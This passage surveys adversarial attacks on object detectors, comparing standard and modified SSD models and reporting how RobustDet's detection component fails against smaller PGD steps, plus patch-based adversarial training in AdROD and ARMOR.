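The standard SSD did better under attacks on the two losses from training, but the modified SSD did better under the other four attacks, with a 15-point lead under mislabeling. Attacking the class loss still hurts the modified SSD most, and it leaves that detector with less mAP than the standard SSD has under its worst attack, DAG.

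A defence can also fail against a familiar loss if the attacker changes the step size. RobustDet, a modified SSD from 2022, has a component that detects whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the network's weights accordingly. Its developers reported 41.5 percent mAP under the class attack. Their PGD steps were as large as the whole budget of 8, so a pixel value that starts unchanged can only be 8 below, equal to or 8 above the original. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with steps of 2 and the same budget, and its mAP fell to 0.7 percent, below the 1.3 percent of an undefended SSD. They found that the component detected only large perturbations and that several small steps evaded it easily. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the older ranking, in which RobustDet beats both Zhang and Wang's method and the class-aware one.

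The same problem affects training against patches. *AdROD* (2026) tested two detectors on semi-transparent patterns after adversarial training with solid patches. The detector that had also trained on the wrong object class performed noticeably worse than the one trained on the right class. *ARMOR* (2026), a training method for aerial images, places random patches on objects instead of optimized ones, so there is no loss to choose. The paper reports that this also protects against attackers who know about the defence.
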